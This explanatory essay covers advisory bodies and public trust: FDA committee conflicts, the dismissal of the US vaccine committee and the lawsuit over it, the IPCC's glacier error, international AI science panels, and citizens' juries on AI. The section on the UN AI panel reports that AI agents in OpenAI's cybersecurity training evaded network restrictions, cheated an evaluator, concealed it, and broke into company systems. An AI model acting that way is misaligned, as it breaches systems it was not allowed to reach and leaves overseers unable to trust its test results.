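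The ranges for members with one tie and members with several overlap a good deal, so the study is weak evidence that several ties are safer than one. The result for advisory boards is stronger, though the size of the effect is uncertain. These results suggest asking whether an AI evaluator works for one developer or several. Working for several would help less on questions such as whether to regulate the whole industry, because all the clients might want the same answer.

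A biased vote also does not necessarily change a committee's decision. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015) examined conflicts of interest and voting. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports Golec and Cooper's argument that conflicts have little practical effect on outcomes. A simple calculation partly supports this argument. Suppose 13 members vote independently and each has a 50% chance of voting yes, so the sponsor has a 50% chance of winning. If two of them have ordinary sponsor-only ties and a 60% chance of voting yes, the sponsor's chance rises to about 55%. If those two sit on the sponsor's advisory board and have an 83% chance of voting yes, it rises to about 65%. Two conflicted members in 13 is close to typical, since about 13% of the people at the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data had a reported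 conflict, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*.

### Ties that the rules miss

The ties discussed so far existed when members voted. The journal *Science* found that many doctors who advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014 later received money or research support from drug companies. These payments do not prove that anyone had promised a reward, but disclosures made before a vote would not show that a member hoped for a consulting contract afterward.

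People at the meetings who are not experts can also have ties to companies. The FDA encourages members of the public who speak there to disclose financial interests but does not require it. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* reports that 43% of public speakers at 161 meetings disclosed a conflict. The committees also include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom belong to groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists.

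Outsiders can't check how the FDA decides which experts have a conflict. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the agency withdrew its guidance on this in 2019 and still hadn't replaced it, although a law had required new guidance more than 13 years earlier. When the FDA lets someone with a financial conflict take part, it publishes the waiver and the reason. When a member only appears to lack impartiality, the FDA can also let them take part, but ethics rules generally stop it from disclosing its decision. At 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, the FDA granted one waiver for a financial conflict and seven permissions for an apparent lack of impartiality.

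### How often the FDA follows its committees

The FDA's decisions usually match its committees' votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later actions and found that 262, or 88%, agreed. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported. It also approved a third of those they opposed, often years later, when new evidence may have emerged.

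*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), an earlier study, found a more cautious agency. When the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was less likely to approve a product. The difference is probably due to the length of the follow-up. According to Daval and colleagues, the earlier study counted only what happened within a year of the vote.

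An 88% agreement rate does not show how much the committees influence the FDA. Advisers may persuade the agency, but they may also guess what it already plans to do. The agency also chooses the members, the questions and whether to ask for advice at all. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They cite research showing that committees reviewed over half of newly approved drugs in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. The FDA may have had good reasons for holding fewer meetings, such as their cost, but an agency that rarely asks for advice can follow nearly all of it and still make most decisions without it.

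The committees vote in public, so everyone can see when the FDA overrules one. Its advisers voted almost unanimously against aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, but the agency approved it. Congress investigated, Medicare refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and the manufacturer eventually withdrew it.

### The committee behind the vaccine schedule

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a vaccine. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends who should get it and when. Its members come from outside the federal government and advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose director can accept or reject their advice.

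Working groups review the evidence and draft proposals. The committee then discusses benefits and harms in public, along with matters such as cost and fairness, and votes. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) explains that ACIP's recommendations affect insurance coverage once the CDC adopts them. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children program covers, so a family that has never heard of ACIP may lose a free vaccine because of one of its votes.

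The Federal Advisory Committee Act has protected the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) since 1972 by requiring open meetings and a balanced membership. But the health secretary still appoints the members.

### Kennedy's case against the old members

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, dismissed all 17 members of the committee, saying he had to free it from industry influence. At his confirmation hearing he had called it "plagued" with conflicts of interest and said that 97% of its members had them.

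Sources differ on where the 97% came from. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) says Kennedy was citing a 2000 congressional report on a single vaccine. Think Global Health, an online magazine, traces the number to a 2009 audit of disclosure forms from all CDC advisory bodies, which counted forms with omissions, not members with conflicts. Neither document covers the people Kennedy dismissed in 2025.

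Kanter and colleagues used the government's database of disclosures to calculate the share of members who reported conflicts at each ACIP meeting. The average was 42.8% in 2000 and 5.0% in 2024. From 2016 to 2024 it was 6.2%, or less than one member at a typical meeting of about 14. Most of these conflicts were research grants. Fewer than 1% of members reported personal income from companies, such as consulting fees or stock. This kind of conflict is closer to the ties that mattered most in the FDA votes.

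Kennedy would have had a strong case in 2000. He can also fairly object that the figures depend on what members chose to report, and the 2009 audit gives a reason to doubt their forms. But the figures may instead overstate conflicts, because ACIP members sometimes listed past ties or ties that the CDC did not count as conflicts. Outsiders can check doctors' declarations against a federal database of company payments. For industry influence to have been widespread, members would have had to hide most of their ties. Kanter is unlikely to be defending the drug industry, since her earlier study is among the best evidence that its money sways votes.

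Peter Lurie, a former senior FDA official who worked on the study, agreed that conflicts of interest matter but said Kennedy was wrong that they were common on vaccine committees, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows*. Even if Kennedy had been right, he could have dismissed only the members with conflicts.

### New members and a court order

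Kennedy chose the replacements himself, and some of them had criticized vaccines. In September 2025 they voted against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). They later weakened the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccines at birth and for Covid vaccines.

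The largest change came on January 5, 2026, when the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. Kennedy's department seems to have made this decision without the new advisers he had picked for the committee. Techdirt, a blog openly hostile to Kennedy, points out that the new schedule imitated Denmark's and that nothing indicated the committee had asked for it.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken the legal requirement for a balanced committee and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of them from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and stopped the January cuts. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the administration appealed only the part of the ruling about the 13 members.

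At a hearing on October 6, some of the appeals judges doubted that part of the order. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The administration's lawyer argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because a court might block his next choices too. By then ACIP had not met since the ruling and had canceled two meetings.

The lawsuit was possible because the committee is based on a public law, whereas nobody outside DeepMind could have sued to save its panel. But the judge could only stop advice he considered unlawful, and he did not reinstate the dismissed experts. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported in September that the CDC had stopped making decisions on vaccines. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference that the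 committee could not consider an early extra dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak or update its advice on seasonal vaccines.

Kennedy can still change the committee's purpose. A new charter in June 2026 narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and increased its focus on other ways of preventing disease. CIDRAP's headline, *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, gives the critics' view of the possible effect. The health department is taking nominations for new members until December 31.

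Pham-Kanter could estimate the effect of money because members with and without financial ties sat on the same committees. ACIP had no such comparison group after June 2025, because one politician had chosen all its members. The evidence of political capture therefore comes from the weak reason for the dismissals, the judge's findings about the replacements, and the direction of their votes. Financial disclosure forms would not have revealed political capture, because a member can take no company money and still owe her seat to someone who wants a particular answer.

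### Whose vaccine advice to trust

Before these events, most people in most countries trusted scientists and wanted them to be more involved in policy, according to *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025). The survey's 71,922 participants answered between November 2022 and August 2023, according to *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*. The survey ended almost two years before Kennedy dismissed the committee, so it cannot show how the dismissals affected trust.

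It also measures only whether people trust scientists, not whether that trust is, in O'Neill's terms, well placed. If Murphy was right about the new members, people who stopped relying on ACIP after June 2025 judged well, though a poll would record a loss of trust.

Doctors and parents can now get vaccine advice from several sources. Medical societies publish their own recommendations, as do groups of states, including an alliance of California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii. Some of the societies are also suing Kennedy, so they are not neutral in the dispute. But readers don't have to take everything the societies say on trust. The Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, publishes the search methods behind its evidence reviews, so other scientists can repeat a search and check whether it left out inconvenient studies. If several societies rely on the same review,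 their agreement adds little evidence beyond the review itself.

These bodies cannot do everything that ACIP did. A medical society can recommend a vaccine but cannot add it to the Vaccines for Children program. Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' advice "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said they lacked the resources to replace a properly staffed committee, according to IDSA Reporter. The newsletter's publisher, the Infectious Diseases Society of America, is one of the groups suing Kennedy, but it has urged qualified experts to apply for seats on his next committee.

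## International science panels on climate and AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) belongs to 195 governments, and no single one can dismiss it, whereas one health secretary could dismiss the whole American vaccine committee. Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. It reviews published research rather than doing its own, and it issues a full assessment every four to six years, as *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) explains.

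People who wanted a trusted source on AI soon thought of copying the IPCC. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treated it as a possible model for a "Commission on Frontier AI", and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) drew lessons from it for a leading AI conference. Three international panels now report or advise on AI. AI companies keep much of the important evidence private, a difficulty that all three panels face and the IPCC mostly avoids.

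### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments and observer organizations nominate scientists to write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel's elected officers choose authors from these nominees, looking for a mix of expertise, regions and views. The IPCC does not pay the authors. For its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications.

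Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. The 2021 volume drew 78,007 comments, or about 333 per author. The authors had to answer each one, and the IPCC published the comments and answers.

Governments then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. A government can object to any sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole and do not edit it. A government that has approved every line of the summary will find it hard to dismiss the science later.

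Governments can remove material that embarrasses them from the summaries of IPCC reports. In 2014 they cut charts that grouped emissions by countries' income, but the full report kept the material, so readers could see what was missing. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that governments with an interest in low estimates of risk had put pressure on the IPCC. They expected AI companies and their home countries to have similar motives.

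### Glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC wrote, in a volume on the effects of climate change, that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. This was badly wrong, as glaciologists later calculated that to disappear by then, the glaciers would have to melt 25 times faster between 1999 and 2035 than they had in the previous four decades.

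One of them, Graham Cogley of Trent University in Canada, helped trace where the date came from. The IPCC had cited a report by WWF, an environmental group. WWF had relied on a 1999 magazine article that reported a scientist's remarks, not a published study. The IPCC chapter's figures for shrinking ice also matched those in a 1996 study, except that the date in the study was 2350.

Review could have prevented the mistake. The Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was, but the authors left it in. When an Indian government paper questioned the claim of rapid melting in 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, almost three years after releasing the volume.

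Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall. But it found that authors had not given enough weight to reviewers' comments on the glaciers, and that the summary on the effects of climate change expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy.

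Over the next two years the IPCC adopted such a policy, a procedure for correcting errors and clearer guidance on expressing uncertainty. It created an executive committee to act between meetings of governments. It also tightened its rules on sources outside scientific journals. Authors can still use them, but must give reviewers access to copies of any that are not publicly available.

Cogley could find the error without anyone's permission by reading the chapter, following its references and comparing the result with published glacier measurements. Critics could also read the Japanese government's question, because the IPCC had published it. Without this public evidence, nobody outside the IPCC could have shown where the date came from, although having the evidence did not guarantee a quick correction.

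### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned a scientific assessment of the most capable AI. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), published in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat.

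Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers. The United States is not among them, although almost two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 were developed there. The advisers comment on drafts but do not approve them, and the writers have full discretion over the text. Governments therefore can't delete a sentence they find inconvenient, but they also commit themselves to less than when they approve an IPCC summary.

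Reviewers of the report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct mistakes that no one else would notice, but they can also point out where the draft exaggerates a danger and stay silent where it understates one. The report lists the reviewing organizations but does not show what changes each one requested. The IPCC publishes its review comments, which do show this.

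Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that they could not see everything, because developers do not disclose much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up in training and how models did in internal tests. The researchers accept some of this secrecy but add that it can hide the use of copyrighted material.

In principle, outsiders could check a company's work by repeating it, but training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the report, these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. No university could afford to build a second model to check whether the company had described the first one accurately.

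The writers put an asterisk beside each reference that an AI company published or that mostly company employees wrote. This warning is useful, but they apply it imperfectly. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of molecules, has no asterisk, although its authors worked at Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Readers can catch that slip, as Cogley caught the IPCC's, because the paper is public, but they could not catch a company that left a bad test result out of its own paper.

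### The UN's forty experts

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General then proposed a list with no more than two people from any one country or employer and none from the UN. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

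Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to say how such ties would influence a member, since some funders of AI companies also fund research on AI's dangers. Full public declarations would at least let readers consider each case.

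Bengio co-chairs this panel as well, with the journalist Maria Ressa. He is an obvious choice, but his role in both means that agreement between the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on July 1, 2026, four months after its first meeting. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, counted 386 references and three months of drafting, and called the report "a citation collage" that lacked conviction. Some of that criticism should be directed at the General Assembly, which told the panel to inform policy without prescribing it. The IPCC works under the same restriction.

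Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a panel loses its authority if it neglects either governments or scientists. Governments want assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its second publication, a brief about one incident, on September 21. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The panel's page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists the two companies' own disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research as the evidence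 behind the brief. METR had agreed to answer only a specific set of questions and not to look for every root cause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that basic security practices had been neglected and, more worryingly, that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), accept only the first conclusion. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak limits, that harmful shortcuts followed, and that the proper remedy is to hold the company liable.

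Both explanations could be true, since a company can be careless with a system that also has bad tendencies. How much weight each deserves depends on internal facts about OpenAI, such as what the training rewarded and whether staff had seen warning signs. The panel had no power to make the company disclose them, so neither it nor its critics could settle the argument.

### The EU panel's power to ask

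The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts selected by the European Commission. They must be independent of AI companies and publicly declare their interests. Unlike the other two panels, this one advises a regulator that can compel companies to answer its questions.

If the experts suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They have to set out the facts and their reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the company. It can also evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint panel members for this.

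Even when they have found nothing alarming, the experts can ask the Commission to request information they need for their ordinary tasks, if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate. A company that refuses or gives false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

### What each panel can get from companies

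| Panel | Can it obtain evidence that companies have not published? | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Seldom needs to, and reviewers must be able to see unpublished sources | Authors rely on other research |
| International AI Safety Report | Only if a company volunteers it | Writers can point out the gap |
| UN panel | Only if a company volunteers it | Members can point out the gap |
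| EU scientific panel | Yes, if the Commission agrees to demand it | The Commission can impose a fine |

The EU panel's advantage depends on the Commission, which may decline to act on the panel's alerts or requests. The Commission's fine against X drew the US Justice Department into the case, so it has reason to expect a similar dispute if it puts pressure on an American AI company.

The experts must also know enough to make a good request. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* argues that existing rules wrongly assume that regulators can observe how frontier AI is developed. An expert who has never heard of a failed safety test cannot easily explain why she needs its results. Researchers who apply for social media data in Europe have the same problem when they must guess what data a platform holds.

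Panel members must keep secret any confidential information they obtain, so the public might learn that the experts had raised an alarm but not see the test that worried them. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic are in roughly the same position. The important difference is that Anthropic could have refused to give METR the evidence.

Several panels could check one another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who recommended several complementary reports by different contributors to reflect countries' differing priorities and expertise. Having several panels would help in judging which risks matter most, but it would help much less in catching a false statement in a company's safety report, because every panel would read the same statement and have nothing to compare it with.

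Developers hold only some of the missing evidence. Kalkar and colleagues list operating logs, complaints and interviews with staff at organizations that use an AI system. A hospital or bank could give a panel such material without the developer's cooperation, though the material would reveal more about errors in daily use than about dangers in an unreleased model.

### Reports that age in months

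Climate scientists can take years over an assessment because the main findings change slowly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The UN panel has found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If complexity means the time a person would need, then at that rate the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of three to eight after one year, and by a factor of at least 380 after five years, about the length of an IPCC cycle.

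The AI panels have adapted by publishing more often. The International AI Safety Report issued two short updates between its first and second editions, and the UN panel plans yearly reports with briefs in between. The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident came out about two months after the events, labeled an "advance unedited version". An IPCC chapter goes through two rounds of outside review, which take long enough for AI companies to release several models, and those reviews still missed the glacier error. A panel that has only weeks to work will make more mistakes, so it needs the IPCC's later reforms even more than the IPCC does, especially a procedure for corrections.

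Participants in the workshop on risk modeling also suggested that an institution could keep up by collecting incident reports and data on how people use AI, with certain events triggering a review of earlier conclusions. This would suit AI better than reviews on a fixed schedule, but it works only if someone outside the company hears about the event. In the summer of 2026 the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face could publish its own account. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the UN panel would have had to rely on OpenAI to report the incident.

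## Citizens' juries on AI

Scientists can estimate how often an AI system makes mistakes, but they have no special authority on how many mistakes people should accept in exchange for something else they value. Citizens' juries ask ordinary residents to consider such trade-offs. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center, an American organization, came up with the idea in 1971. He believed ordinary people could help with complicated public problems if they had time to learn about and discuss them.

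### How two British juries worked

In February 2019, one jury in Manchester and another in Coventry each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions, even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance on the subject with the Alan Turing Institute. It commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research center at the University of Manchester.

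According to van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 451 people applied to be jurors, and most of those chosen had applied through a job website. The organizers picked 18 for each city, roughly matching England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match public opinion, and 64% of both the jurors and the respondents to a national survey were uncomfortable with letting automated systems make more decisions without a human. The organizers used telephone interviews to rule out anyone with expertise or a personal stake. Each juror got £500, which helps people who could not otherwise give up a week. The jurors were probably a broader mix than a public meeting would attract, but nearly all of them had chosen to answer an advertisement.

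A social enterprise called Citizens' Juries c.i.c., rather than the jurors, set the program and recruited the witnesses. The juries' funders helped it develop the scenarios. One witness argued for accuracy and another for explanations, while others gave neutral accounts of the technology and the law. Jurors could question all of them. Before the juries met, three people with no stake in the result checked the slides, scenarios and questionnaires for bias. The organizers also published these materials. This is an important safeguard, because anyone trying to steer a jury could slant the briefing more easily than interfere with the vote.

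### Accuracy or an explanation

Jurors considered four decisions: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donor kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders could enter a rehabilitation program instead of facing prosecution. For each one they chose among three imaginary systems. System A was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully. System B was right 85% of the time and could show which factors mattered, but not how. System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

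In 1,000 decisions, A would make 250 mistakes, B 150 and C 50. Anyone who preferred A to C accepted 200 more mistakes for the sake of explanations.

| Decision | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Rehabilitation or prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

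In the medical cases, jurors mainly wanted the right answer quickly. "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won", one group wrote about kidney matching. They cared less about accuracy in hiring because they doubted that a job has one best candidate. They also thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. The offenders' case led to the most passionate debate. Some jurors doubted that a machine could judge whether someone would reoffend. Many wanted a way to spot bias and challenge a decision, while others pointed out that police officers are biased too.

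Thirteen of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for a kidney patient to get an explanation, but only three gave up any accuracy to provide one. Asking only whether explanations matter would not have revealed this difference. Van der Veer and her co-authors cite a survey with this limitation, in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI but were not asked what they would give up for it.

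The two juries voted similarly except on hiring. Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. Both juries had seen the same materials and presentations. If all 36 jurors had voted independently, a gap this large would occur by chance in any one scenario only about 2% of the time. But jurors spend days talking to one another, so 18 votes from one jury provide less information than 18 independent opinions would. The result of a single jury on hiring would have depended on the city.

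### What the jurors could not know

No expert can work out whether a chance to challenge a decision is worth 200 extra mistakes, because the answer depends on what people value. A jury is a good way to find out what people think once they understand the choice. But the organizers made up the accuracy figures to keep the choice clear, so if a hospital bought a stroke system whose maker claimed 95% accuracy, the votes would be no evidence for that claim. Someone would have to test the system on real cases. Jurors could not do this themselves, but they could ask whether anyone independent had, and they could judge the witnesses' honesty by signs like those Anderson recommends.

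A briefing can also build a disputed fact into a question about values. The ICO acknowledged in *Project explAIn* (2019) that some experts call the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one, since even highly accurate systems can be explained. Where that is true, jurors who voted for C gave up an explanation they could have had without losing accuracy. The ICO also admitted that the briefing arguably left out how robust the systems were, and that the questions may have led jurors to think about the many patients with a correct diagnosis instead of the few with a wrong one. A later survey study, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, supports the jurors' preference for accuracy. But it also told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable, so it cannot show that people have to choose between the two.

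The witnesses also differed between scenarios. Jurors heard about medicine from a stroke charity worker and a patient waiting for a kidney. They heard about hiring from recruitment agency staff but not from a rejected applicant, who might have made a stronger case for explanations.

Van der Veer and her co-authors report that the juries' findings informed the regulator's guidance, which tells organizations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions. The regulator had also consulted 57 people at roundtables, 43 of them from the private sector. They generally found the jurors' demands modest, and some said that companies blame technical difficulty when the real obstacle is cost. The regulator then decided how much weight to give each group.

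### Public input at Anthropic and Meta

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was training Claude on a "constitution", a list of principles that its employees had compiled. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants voted online on short statements and could add their own. They heard no witnesses. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family.

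Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept those that scored above about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and passes. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement with 98% support in the larger group and 62% in the smaller one also has 86% support overall, but it scores only 0.61 and fails.

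This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions people disagree on most. Participants proposed both putting the common good before individual rights and putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither proposal made it into the public constitution.

The researchers chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They also removed statements they considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, including one that would have kept people with a criminal record from using AI. Participants could therefore influence how the chatbot answered but not who could use it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post on the project, discloses many of these judgment calls. The team also published the votes and its code, so critics can check how a different cutoff would have changed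 the public constitution.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of the test.

Anthropic decided how to use the result, and changed little. It reported in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) that it had added one principle from the exercise, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were ones it had published in May 2023. Anthropic replaced the list with a new constitution in January 2026, crediting feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models but mentioning no public panel. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay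 in the *California Law Review*, objects that the new document leaves the decisions to Anthropic and that its thoroughness makes open political questions look settled.

Meta's Community Forums used deliberative polling, in which people answer the same survey before and after discussing the subject in small groups, to show how far the discussion changed their minds. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a forum on chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, announced the results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* and promised more forums.

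Meta's next Community Forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents. One of its two questions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" The wording assumes that they should. Stanford publishes the final reports, which makes it harder for Meta to hide an unwelcome result, but Meta commits only to letting the findings "inform" its product and policy decisions.

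Some newer efforts try to stop companies from setting the agenda. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents the whole world and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for such assemblies to have a role in international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still designing community assemblies with its supporters.

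The Brussels regional government planned an assembly of about 65 residents for the fall of 2026. The assembly would discuss digital technology in general and make recommendations to the government. Hannaert (2026) reports in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* that two staff from a local AI institute would be among the experts advising the assembly.

### Trusted proxies or blind deference

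Most people will never sit on a citizens' jury, but they still have to decide whether to trust its verdict. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that citizens could use such panels as trusted proxies. Nobody has time to study every public question, so people already leave much of the thinking to others. Warren and Gastil add that political institutions do little to help citizens choose whom to trust, and think that a panel of fellow citizens who have studied the subject could provide some of that help.

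Lafont objects that the panelists resemble the public only when they arrive. In the 2019 juries, for example, the jurors started out about as uneasy about automated decisions as the rest of the country, but in the medical cases nearly all of them chose a system that explained nothing. These were different questions, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their mind. Still, a citizen who remains uneasy may wonder why she should defer to people who may no longer think as she does. Lafont starts from an ideal of self-government in which citizens justify policies to one another. If a panel's verdict settles the matter, people who were not there have to obey a policy that nobody has justified to them.

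Goodin (2020) replies in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that people can use their own judgment about when to defer, how far and to whom. Someone might read the list of witnesses and decide to trust the British juries on kidneys but not on hiring. Ballange (2024) is stricter, arguing that people should trust a panel's recommendations only if its deliberations were open to the public throughout and its members can justify the result to those who did not take part. The British juries met part of this standard, since the organizers published the briefing materials and each jury's report in the jury's own words.

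Lafont accepts much of this. According to a summary of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she wants panels to help the wider public see what is at stake in a decision, and to warn people when a policy goes against their interests so that they can put pressure on politicians. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* defends these uses over giving panels the power to decide, so she and her critics disagree mainly about how much power panels should have. By her standard, the British juries and the company exercises shared a weakness, because they were mainly meant to advise a regulator or a company, even though anyone could read the results.

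### The test in Oregon

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens spend three to five days studying one ballot measure, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. They hear expert witnesses and weigh each side's claims, then write an advisory statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* examined the review's statement on a measure to lengthen sentences for some repeat sex offenders and jail repeat drunk drivers. In an online experiment, reading the statement affected what voters knew, how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey also linked use of the statement to people's votes, though some findings were mixed. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose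 to read a voters' pamphlet may differ from those who don't.

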